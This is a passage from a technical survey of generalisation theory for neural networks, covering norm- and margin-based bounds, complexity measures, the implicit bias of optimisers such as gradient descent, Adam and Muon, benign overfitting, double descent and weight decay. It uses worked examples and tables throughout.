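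$$E(\hat h)-\hat E(\hat h)=\big[E(\hat h)-E(Q)\big]+\big[E(Q)-\hat E(Q)\big]+\big[\hat E(Q)-\hat E(\hat h)\big].$$

Uniform convergence is needed only for the middle part. The substitute usually fits the training data less well, which makes the last part larger, but it has a smaller generalisation gap.

They demonstrated this with strings of $2d$ zeros and ones, labelled by whether at most half of the entries are ones. Their classifier labels every string correctly except those whose exact opposite is in the training set, which it mislabels unless the string itself is there too. With strings of length 40 and 10,000 training examples, it mislabels at most 10,000 of about a trillion strings, so its error is practically zero. But its error on the set of the training strings' opposites is almost always 100%, and that set is as likely to be drawn as the training set itself. Uniform convergence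 therefore fails for the same reason as before.

The substitute is built from the training strings with the first $k$ entries of each redrawn at random. This spreads its mistakes over so many strings that it gets almost all of the opposites right. Negrea and colleagues' bound on the generalisation gap of the original classifier is about 7% when 20 of the 40 entries are redrawn, and 0.005% when 30 are.

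The second example from Negrea and colleagues is linear regression with more weights than examples, where the least-squares solution of smallest norm fits noisy labels exactly. They replace this solution with the one the same method would find if the labels had no noise. Uniform convergence works for the substitute but fails for the original. They first claimed this under slightly weaker conditions on the inputs than earlier work needed, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem uses the earlier conditions.

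This answers the claim that uniform convergence is useless for classifiers that fit their training data exactly. It doesn't make the norm-based bounds useful for deep networks, because someone still has to find a suitable substitute for a trained network and show that its error is close to the network's own. In both examples, the true rule behind the labels was known.

### Ranking networks

A quantity can predict which network will generalise better without being part of any bound. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls such a quantity a complexity measure. Ideally, networks with a lower value have a smaller generalisation gap.

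Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Earlier papers had mostly tested a new measure on a handful of models. To score a measure, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of networks and checks whether the measure and the gap put them in the same order:

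$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A measure that orders every pair correctly scores 1, one that orders every pair wrongly scores $-1$, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

If deeper networks in a collection have both larger gaps and larger norms, the norm will score highly as a predictor of the gap even if depth causes both. Jiang and colleagues therefore varied the training settings systematically, including depth, width, learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and also computed the correlation while changing only one setting at a time.

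Several norm-based measures, including some built on the product of spectral norms, had negative correlations, so the network with the higher value was more likely to be the one that generalised better. Measures of sharpness, which record how much noise the weights can take before the training error rises, did best overall.

Nagarajan and Kolter's results on batch size help explain the negative correlations. With 16,384 training images, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the norm-based bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Small batches make the updates noisier, so the weights move further from their starting values. The bounds therefore rank networks that differ only in batch size in the wrong order.

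In 2020 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Daniel Roy and others reanalysed this kind of experiment, judging each measure by its worst result across many small, controlled comparisons. They chose this stricter standard because a measure that predicts well on average may still fail every time one particular setting changes, and a theory of generalisation should not have such exceptions. No measure did better than chance by that standard, including those based on sharpness. A single unusual comparison can make a measure fail this test, but the results do show that none of the average correlations is a general law.

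Margins have done better than norms in such studies. In an earlier paper, Yiding Jiang, Dilip Krishnan and two colleagues predicted the generalisation gap from the distribution of margins on the training set. They estimated each example's distance from the decision boundary by dividing its raw margin by the gradient, or how fast the margin changes with the input. They did the same at several hidden layers, rescaled the distances by the spread of the layer's outputs, and summarised each distribution by a few numbers such as its quartiles. A linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers predicted the gaps of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 very well.

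This supports the part of the old theory that concerns margins. The whole distribution of margins was more informative than the smallest margin, as Schapire and colleagues had argued for boosting, and the margins had to be normalised. But the normalisation used the gradient at each example and the spread of the outputs, both measured on the data, instead of a product of weight norms. The regression also has to be fitted to networks whose generalisation gaps are known, so it can predict the gap but gives no guarantee for a new kind of network.

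### Refinements in 2026

Theorists have continued to change how norms enter the bounds. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, started from the 2017 proof that adds noise to the weights. That proof adds the same amount of noise to every weight, although some directions in weight space affect the output far more than others. Yi and colleagues choose the noise to make the bound as small as possible. If the output has sensitivity $a$ to a given direction, that direction gets noise with variance proportional to

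$$\frac{1}{1+c\,a^2},$$

where $c$ grows with the squared weight norm and shrinks with the squared margin.

The improvement depends on the assumptions about the sensitivities. For layers of width $h$, the old bound has a factor of $h\ln(Lh)$ under the square root, where $L$ is the number of layers. If all directions may be equally sensitive, the new factor is $h^2$, which is worse for wide networks. If only as many directions matter as there are classes, $K$, the factor falls to $K$. With ten layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, the whole bound is then about 30 times smaller. The bound still contains the product of spectral norms, though, and a factor of 30 makes little difference to values like those in the MNIST table. Yi and colleagues derive similar bounds for convolutional networks, using the norms of the small filters instead of those of the full matrices, but do not evaluate them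 on trained networks.

In *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) study transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer alternates between attention, which passes information between the words of a text, and feedforward layers, which process each word separately. Sakai and Imaizumi measure each weight matrix by $S_p=\sum_i\sigma_i^p$, where the $\sigma_i$ are its singular values and $p$ is between 0 and 2. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, $S_2=25$ is the squared Frobenius norm, $S_1=7$ is the trace norm, and $S_0=2$ is the rank, the number of nonzero singular values.

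Their proof splits a matrix into a part with a few large singular values, which has low rank, and a remainder with a small Frobenius norm. For $L$ blocks with matrices of size $N\times N$, the main factor in the bound is

$$\left(S_p\cdot C^{pL}\cdot L^{2(p+1)}\cdot N^{p+1}\right)^{1/(p+2)},$$

where $C$ comes from the spectral norms and limits how much each block can amplify an error. The user can choose $p$ after training, separately for each matrix. With 12 blocks and $C=2$, earlier norm-based bounds for transformers contain the factor $2^{12}=4{,}096$. Here the corresponding factor is 64 at $p=2$ and disappears altogether at $p=0$.

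Sakai and Imaizumi computed the main factor in their bound for small published versions of BERT, an early transformer language model. It grew more slowly with depth and width than the factor from an earlier norm-based bound. But the best choice of $p$ was 0 for every matrix in every model. An $N\times N$ matrix of rank $r$ takes roughly $2rN$ numbers to describe, so at $p=0$ the bound is essentially a parameter count for low-rank matrices rather than a measure of their norms. They compare only growth rates, and expect the complete bounds to be vacuous. Their theorem covers a simplified transformer without the residual connections that real ones use.

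Li and Xu made a larger change by measuring the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the weights. If the outputs of a wide layer mostly vary in a few directions, the weights that act on the other directions hardly matter. Let $d_l$ be the width of layer $l$ and $k_l$ the number of directions in which its inputs vary noticeably. In simplified form, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

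$$\text{generalisation gap}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_l (d_l+d_{l-1})\,k_l}.$$

The full version of the sum is called the Riemannian dimension. Each trained network has its own value, so the bound doesn't assign one capacity to a whole set of networks. The product of spectral norms still affects which directions count as noticeable, but otherwise it enters the bound only through a logarithm, which turns a factor of $10^{15}$ into about 35.

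In the widest MNIST network, the inputs to the later layers varied noticeably in only 12 to 59 of 4,096 directions. The Riemannian dimension fell from $6.4\times10^7$ for the narrowest network to $4.8\times10^7$ for the widest, while the 2017 norm measure rose almost fivefold. Li and Xu also computed the Riemannian dimension for ResNets (convolutional networks with residual connections) trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The fourth column below uses the same rough conversion as before.

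| Network | Weights | Riemannian dimension | Square root of dimension over examples | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | $8.8\times10^6$ | 13.3 | 7.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | $1.0\times10^7$ | 14.1 | 7.0% |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 million | $6.3\times10^6$ | 11.3 | 6.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | $5.2\times10^6$ | 10.2 | 6.4% |
| ResNet-74 | 1.14 million | $3.2\times10^6$ | 8.0 | 6.2% |
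| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | $2.6\times10^6$ | 7.2 | 5.8% |

These values are far smaller than those of the older norm-based bounds, but the bounds are still vacuous, since even the best value is 720% before any constants, and the value for the widest MNIST network is about 2,800%. For all six ResNets, the dimension is also larger than the number of weights, partly because the calculation treats convolutional layers as if they were fully connected.

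The Riemannian dimension does better at ranking. It puts 13 of the 15 pairs of ResNets in the right order, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.73. These networks differ only in depth, so this is a much easier test than the one Jiang and colleagues set. On Li and Xu's seven MNIST networks, it orders 11 of 21 pairs correctly and the 2017 measure orders 13, but the generalisation gaps are too similar for either count to mean much.

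Two further points make the ResNet values less certain. First, to save memory, Li and Xu compressed the layer outputs to at most an eighth of their dimensions before counting directions. For ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, the reported counts equal that maximum at every layer they list, so the true counts may be higher. Second, the theorem they evaluated assumes that the directions visible in the training data capture nearly all the variation in new data. Whether trained networks satisfy this assumption is an open problem. Li and Xu prove another version without it, but that version depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so nobody can compute it from a training set.

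## 2004–2026: Large margins and small norms without a penalty

In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that training favours networks with small norms even without weight decay. This would be an implicit bias, which is a training algorithm's tendency to pick particular solutions even when no penalty favours them. Theorists had already proved results of this kind for boosting.

### Boosting in small steps

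AdaBoost's loss contains no norm, but *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2004) showed that boosting approximately minimises its loss subject to a cap on the l1 norm of the voting weights. The cap rises as the rounds go on. If some vote separates the training examples, the constrained solution approaches the largest possible l1 margin as the cap rises, although AdaBoost itself does not always reach that margin.

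This happens because the exponential loss depends almost entirely on the smallest margin once the weights are large. For example, suppose two votes on 1,000 examples have smallest margins of 0.3 and 0.2, and the voting weights of each are scaled to add up to $B$. The first vote's total loss is at most $1{,}000\,e^{-0.3B}$, and the second's is at least $e^{-0.2B}$. Once $B$ passes about 69, the first vote has the lower loss, whatever the other margins are.

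Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, proved that shortening boosting's steps is enough to get close to the largest margin. Let $\gamma$ be that margin. By the minimax theorem that Breiman used, some base classifier has an edge $\gamma_t$ of at least $\gamma$ in every round $t$. Give it a voting weight of $\nu\gamma_t$, where $\nu$ is a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1. Each round then multiplies the average exponential loss by at most $e^{-\nu(2-\nu)\gamma_t^2/2}$. No single example can contribute more than the total loss of all $n$ examples, so after $T$ rounds every raw margin is at least

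$$\frac{\nu(2-\nu)}{2}\sum_t\gamma_t^2 - \ln n.$$

The voting weights add up to at most $\nu\sum_t\gamma_t$. Dividing the raw margin by this sum, and using $\gamma_t\ge\gamma$, gives

$$\text{smallest margin} \ge \left(1-\frac{\nu}{2}\right)\gamma - \frac{\ln n}{\nu\gamma T}$$

once $T$ is large enough for the raw margins to be positive.

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.2$, full steps ($\nu=1$) guarantee a margin of 0.097 after 10,000 rounds, and the guarantee never exceeds 0.1. Steps a tenth as long guarantee 0.155 after 10,000 rounds and 0.187 after 100,000. Jerome Friedman had already recommended shorter steps, known as shrinkage, for gradient boosting because they worked well in practice.

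The theorem shows the vote that boosting converges to, but not whether that vote predicts best. Arc-gv and LPboosting also widened the smallest margin, but they usually predicted worse than AdaBoost.

### Gradient descent and the support vector machine

A similar result links gradient descent to support vector machines. The logistic loss of an example with raw margin $q$ is $\ln(1+e^{-q})$, which is positive for every finite $q$. If a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent can therefore always lower the loss by making the weights longer. Their norm grows without limit, but predictions depend only on their direction.

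Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the support vector machine. For small enough steps and any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with a raw margin of at least 1 on every example. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows at most like $\ln\ln t$.

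The intuition again comes from the exponential tail of the loss. An example with raw margin $q$ contributes about $e^{-q}$ times its input to the update. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the update, because the other contributions shrink much faster. The weights therefore become a combination of these examples with positive coefficients. The support vector machine's solution has the same form, and this form and the margin conditions together determine it uniquely. The full proof also has to show that the direction converges and that the neglected terms have a small sum.

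A two-point example shows how slow the convergence is. Take the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac12)$, both with label $+1$. The support vector machine needs $w_1\ge1$ and $w_2/2\ge1$, so its solution is $(1,2)$. Now train from zero on the exponential loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each weight follows its own equation,

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=e^{-w_1},\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=\tfrac12e^{-w_2/2},$$

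with the solutions $w_1=\ln(1+t)$ and $w_2=2\ln(1+t/4)$.

| Time $t$ | Loss | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Ratio $w_2/w_1$ | Distance from boundary to nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.271 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.41 | 0.408 |
| $10^4$ | 0.0005 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 1.70 | 0.431 |
| $10^6$ | 0.000005 | 13.8 | 24.9 | 1.80 | 0.437 |
| $10^{12}$ | $5\times10^{-12}$ | 27.6 | 52.5 | 1.90 | 0.442 |
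| Limit | 0 | | | 2 | 0.447 |

The second input is shorter, so its weight grows more slowly at first and takes a very long time to catch up. In general, the loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance to the limiting direction falls only like $1/\ln t$ for almost all data sets.

This is a possible reason to keep training long after the training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) without a penalty.

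| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training error | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled even though the validation error fell. Larger weights make the network more confident, which raises the loss on the images it still gets wrong. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop training. But most of the fall in validation error came before epoch 400, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a slowly widening margin improves predictions.

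### Deep networks and stationary points

The proof for linear classifiers relies on convexity, which deep networks lack. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) extended part of the result to networks whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights. ReLU networks without offsets have this property, with the power equal to their number of layers, $L$.

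Let $\theta$ be the list of all weights, $q_i$ the raw margin on example $i$ and $\mathcal L=\sum_ie^{-q_i}$ the exponential loss. Lyu and Li track a smoothed version of the normalised margin,

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\ln(1/\mathcal L)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}.$$

It approaches the ordinary smallest margin divided by $\lVert\theta\rVert^L$ as the weights grow, and under gradient flow it never falls once the loss is below 1. The proof for the exponential loss takes three steps.

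1. Write $\nu=\sum_iq_ie^{-q_i}$. Because the output scales as the $L$-th power of the weights, the downhill direction of the loss has a component of $L\nu/\lVert\theta\rVert$ along $\theta$. So $\ln\lVert\theta\rVert$ grows at the rate $L\nu/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$.

2. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is at least the square of that one component, $L^2\nu^2/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$.

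3. No example's loss exceeds the total, so every $q_i$ is at least $\ln(1/\mathcal L)$, and therefore $\nu\ge\mathcal L\ln(1/\mathcal L)$.

Combining these gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\ln\frac1{\mathcal L}\;\ge\;\frac{L^2\nu^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2\,\mathcal L\ln(1/\mathcal L)}\;\ge\;\frac{L^2\nu}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\;=\;L\,\frac{d}{dt}\ln\lVert\theta\rVert,$$

so the logarithm of $\tilde\gamma$ cannot fall.

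A margin can keep rising without reaching the maximum. Lyu and Li proved that the weights approach the direction of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of minimising $\lVert\theta\rVert$ with all raw margins at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, which guarantee the best solution for a linear classifier but not for a network.

A network with two hidden ReLU units can get stuck in this way. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 150°, both with label $+1$. Suppose the first unit starts out pointing midway between them, with a positive output weight, and the second points in the opposite direction. The second unit outputs zero on both inputs, so it receives no gradient and never changes. The first unit alone has to classify both inputs, and a raw margin of 1 requires half the sum of squared weights to be $1/\cos75°\approx3.86$. With a separate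 unit pointing at each input, 2 would be enough. Training therefore converges to a normalised margin 52% as large as the largest possible.

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that a layer's weights are locally optimal, given the other layers, if no unit in that layer or above it has an input of exactly zero on any training example at the limit. The weights may still not be globally optimal.

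### Each optimiser has its own norm

The Euclidean norm appears in these results because gradient descent measures step length in that norm. Steepest descent in another norm takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size in that norm. With the l1 norm, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, as boosting does. With the max norm, the largest absolute value of any weight, the best step changes every weight by the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient.

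These methods behave differently even on a single training example, $(2,1)$ with label $+1$. Starting from zero, each moves in a straight line.

| Method | Direction of the weights | l1 margin | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight at a time | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Signs only | (1, 1) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

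Each method has the largest margin in its own column. In 2018 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues proved more generally that, for linear classifiers on separable data, steepest descent approaches the largest margin in the norm that defines its steps.

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, is close to the sign method. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is near plus or minus one. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that Adam approaches the largest max-norm margin for linear classifiers if the learning rate, which scales the steps, shrinks suitably towards zero.

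Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, is similarly connected to the spectral norm. It averages recent gradients into a matrix and, in its ideal form, sets all of that matrix's nonzero singular values to 1. Apart from the averaging, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) showed that ideal Muon approaches the largest spectral-norm margin in linear classification.

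Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended both results to networks whose output is smooth and scales with the weights. They assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the learning rate falls fast enough. The limit is again only a stationary point. For Muon, the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer, $s$, so the product of the spectral norms of $L$ layers is at most $s^L$. A wide margin in this norm therefore limits one of the main factors in the 2017 bounds for deep networks, but not the row lengths or Frobenius norms that those bounds also contain.

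They tested the theory by training two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and a sign method the largest max-norm margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. The ranking was the same with ordinary ReLU units, which the theorems cover only under a further assumption.

### What happens in the optimisers people run

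These results describe idealised versions of Adam and Muon. Practical Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$, typically $10^{-8}$, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The gradients eventually become much smaller than $\epsilon$. The denominator is then almost constant, so Adam behaves like gradient descent and approaches the Euclidean margin.

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this takes. If the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt t$, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after about $\ln(1/\epsilon)^2$ steps, or roughly 340 for the usual $\epsilon$, ignoring constants. At that point the classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin. Getting close to the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$, because the weight norm is already large and grows only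 logarithmically under gradient descent. If the learning rate falls like $1/t$, the number of steps is exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$. The late change of direction can make predictions better or worse, depending on the data.

The number of examples used per step also affects which solution training approaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam approaches the max-norm solution if it uses all the examples at every step, but the Euclidean solution if it uses one example at a time.

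The learning rate can remove the bias towards any fixed norm. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied Adam without $\epsilon$ on deep linear networks, which have no ReLU units. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, the gradients shrink so fast that Adam's running average of their squares consists mostly of old values. The denominators in Adam's updates settle into fixed proportions that depend on the course of training. Adam is then biased towards a wide margin in a Euclidean norm whose weighting differs between training runs. No single squared norm therefore describes the limit of every run, and different starting points can lead to different solutions on the same data.

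Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, found that practical Muon loses its spectral bias in linear classification. Exact singular values take a lot of computation, so practical Muon divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm plus $10^{-7}$, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Once the gradients are far below $10^{-7}$, the divisor stays close to $10^{-7}$, and the five applications multiply each tiny singular value by about 485. This leaves the singular values' proportions unchanged, so the updates are proportional to ordinary gradients and the weights approach the largest Frobenius margin.

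Their simplest example has one training input, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The best weights for the Frobenius norm have diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and those for the spectral norm have equal entries. Practical Muon approaches a ratio of 2. Without the constant, the ratio stays between 0.56 and 0.75, which is optimal for neither norm. Wu and colleagues can restore the spectral limit with a different polynomial and a number of polynomial steps that grows over time, reaching 69 by the millionth update.

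For a real network, the bias that matters is the one present when training stops. Fan and Szepesvári's results suggest that an optimiser can stay near the margin of its idealised version throughout a realistic run. Nobody has proved this for large networks trained on small batches.

### Fitting noise without harm

Implicit bias leads training to the available solution with the widest margin or the smallest norm, but that margin may still be narrow or that norm large. Soudry and colleagues' theorem holds for random labels too, as long as some linear classifier fits them.

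Mikhail Belkin, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal tested the norm-based bounds on kernel machines in *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018). They trained kernel classifiers to fit every training label, including labels they had corrupted at random. The classifiers still predicted nearly as well as the noise allowed. But fitting noisy labels by a fixed raw margin requires a large norm. For the Gaussian kernel and inputs in $d$ dimensions, they proved that the norm must grow at least as fast as

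$$A\,e^{B\,n^{1/d}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $A$ and $B$ are positive constants. The usual bounds divide a power of the norm by a power of $n$, so they grow without limit as the data increase.

The theorem implies little about moderate samples in many dimensions, since $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.014 for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Noise is also a problem for the bounds. If random labels make an error rate of 10% unavoidable, a classifier with zero training error must have a generalisation gap of at least 10 percentage points. A useful bound would have to be only slightly above that value, but a proof that is loose by a factor of four gives a bound of 40 points.

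These experiments are relevant to neural networks because very wide networks can behave almost like kernel machines during training. Belkin's survey *Fit without fear* (2021) treats this as evidence that kernels are a key to understanding deep learning, but leaves open whether they can fully explain how networks generalise.

In 2020 Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler explained when fitting noise does little harm in linear regression and called the effect benign overfitting. They studied the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, which gradient descent on the squared error reaches when it starts at zero.

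Suppose the inputs vary strongly in 10 directions, with variance 1 in each, and weakly in a million others, with variance 0.00001 in each. The targets are a linear function of the strong directions only, with weight vector $w^*$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. There are 1,000 training examples.

In the weak directions, the examples are almost at right angles to each other, and each has a squared length of about 10. If the strong directions leave an error $r_i$ on example $i$, the classifier can remove it with a weight along that example's own weak part. This adds $r_i^2/10$ to the squared norm. The smallest-norm fit therefore minimises

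$$\lVert w_{\text{strong}}\rVert^2+\frac1{10}\sum_ir_i^2,$$

which is the same as ordinary regression on the strong directions with a weight penalty of $\lambda=10$. The weak directions do the work of the extra coordinates that Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini gave to every input, except that here they come with the data.

A new input's weak part is almost at right angles to all the training examples, so the memorised noise hardly affects its prediction. This memorised noise adds about $0.001\sigma^2$ to the squared error, and noise in the 10 strong weights adds about $0.01\sigma^2$. Fitting all the noise therefore raises the squared error about 1% above the unavoidable error.

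For the general case, order the variances from largest to smallest as $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ and let the first $k$ directions count as strong. Bartlett and his co-authors proved that the cost of fitting the noise is, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}\right),\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

They choose the smallest $k$ for which the total variance of the remaining directions is at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. $R_k$ measures how many weak directions share the variance. It is a million in the example. With only 2,000 weak directions, $n/R_k$ would be 0.5, and fitting the noise would no longer be harmless.

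The usual norm bound does not show this. In the example, memorising the noise in $n$ examples takes a squared weight norm of about $n\sigma^2/10$, and the inputs have a squared length $R^2$ of about 20. For exact fits, norm-based bounds on the squared error have a main term of order $\lVert w\rVert^2R^2/n$. Here that term is about $2\sigma^2$ before constants, and it does not shrink as $n$ grows.

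In 2021 Frederic Koehler, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro showed that a sharper norm-based argument succeeds. They bounded the error only for weight vectors that fit the training data exactly, so their argument avoids the two-sided uniform convergence that fails in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. For Gaussian inputs, every exact fit with norm at most $B$ has a squared error on new data of at most about

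$$\frac{B^2}{n}\times(\text{total variance of the weak directions}).$$

The constant in front approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided there are few strong directions compared with the number of examples and many weak ones. In the example, $B^2$ is about $n\sigma^2/10+\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ and the weak variance is 10. The bound is therefore about $\sigma^2+10\lVert w^*\rVert^2/n$, which approaches the unavoidable error $\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows.

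A norm-based bound can thus explain benign overfitting in this setting, but only if its constant is almost exact and it treats strong and weak directions separately. The proof achieves both by assuming that the inputs are Gaussian. The margin bounds of the 1990s hold for any distribution, but this generality makes their constants far too large for noisy data.

### Double descent, drawn against the norm

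The smallest-norm solution also explains double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains parameters. The peak comes where the model can only just fit the training data. Belkin and others made the effect widely known in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to three decades earlier. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the curve appears when people measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure. Early stopping can remove the peak.

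Linear regression shows what changes if we use the norm instead. Suppose there are 100 training examples and many independent features with variance 1. In the true rule, the first 20 features each have a squared weight of 0.05 and the rest have zero weight. The noise has variance 0.2. Each model uses the first $p$ features and takes the least-squares solution, or the one with the smallest norm if several fit exactly. Standard formulas give these averages.

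| Features $p$ | Squared norm of the weights | Squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 98 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| 110 | 3.13 | 2.51 |
| 150 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.12 |

From top to bottom, the error falls, rises to a peak near 100 features and falls again. The norm also peaks there, because a model that can barely fit the noise needs very large weights to do so. Adding more features creates more ways to fit the data, so the shortest solution gets shorter. The error rises slightly again at 1,000 features, because the shortest solution then spreads too much of its weight over useless features. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better.

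If we plot the error against the norm, the second descent disappears. Models with fewer than 100 features form one U-shaped curve, and those with more than 100 form another. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the exact relation between norm and test error for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with random, fixed hidden weights. They too found that the relation changes where the model begins to fit the data exactly, but they found no double descent.

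The norm still does not determine the error by itself. In the table, the models with 20 and 150 features have almost the same squared norm (1.05 and 1.07), but their errors are 0.25 and 0.94. The smaller model uses only the 20 features that matter, while the larger one also puts weight on 130 features that are only noise.

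## 2017–2026: What weight decay and spectral norm control do in practice

Training can favour small norms even without a penalty, but most people who train large networks still shrink the weights explicitly. Since 2017, experiments have shown that this often helps for reasons unrelated to capacity.

### When the scale of the weights doesn't matter

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers. The best-known kind, batch normalisation, takes the weighted sums that a unit computes for a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If three examples give sums of 2, 4 and 6, the layer outputs −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the weights changes the sums to 4, 8 and 12, but the layer's output stays the same.

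Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that penalising the weights in normalised layers can't make the function simpler, because the network can compute the same function with tiny weights as with large ones. Shrinking these weights doesn't even reduce the raw margins, as it would in a network without normalisation. Only weights outside the normalised layers, such as those of the last layer, can change the size of the outputs.

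The scale of the weights does affect training. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, and a step of a given length rotates a vector twice as long by half the angle, so each step rotates the weights a quarter as far. In general, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ behaves as if its learning rate were $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which van Laarhoven calls the effective learning rate.

A short calculation shows what weight decay does to it. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient when $\lVert w\rVert=1$, and treat it as constant. The gradient is at right angles to $w$, because moving along $w$ changes nothing. By Pythagoras, each step therefore adds $\eta^2g^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the squared length of $w$. Weight decay multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, which removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The two effects balance when

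$$\lVert w\rVert^4=\frac{\eta g^2}{2\lambda},\qquad\text{and the angle per step is then}\qquad\frac{\eta g}{\lVert w\rVert^2}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $g=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the weights settle at a length of 2.24 and turn by 0.57° per step. Quadrupling $\lambda$ shortens them to 1.58 and doubles the angle. Without decay, weights that start at length 1 keep growing, and the angle per step falls to 0.4° after 10,000 steps and 0.04° after a million. Weight decay thus keeps the network learning at a steady rate without changing the set of functions it can compute.

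Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. For plain gradient descent, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$, as the formula predicts. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference unless $\lambda$ was very large.

### Image classifiers: better generalisation through noise

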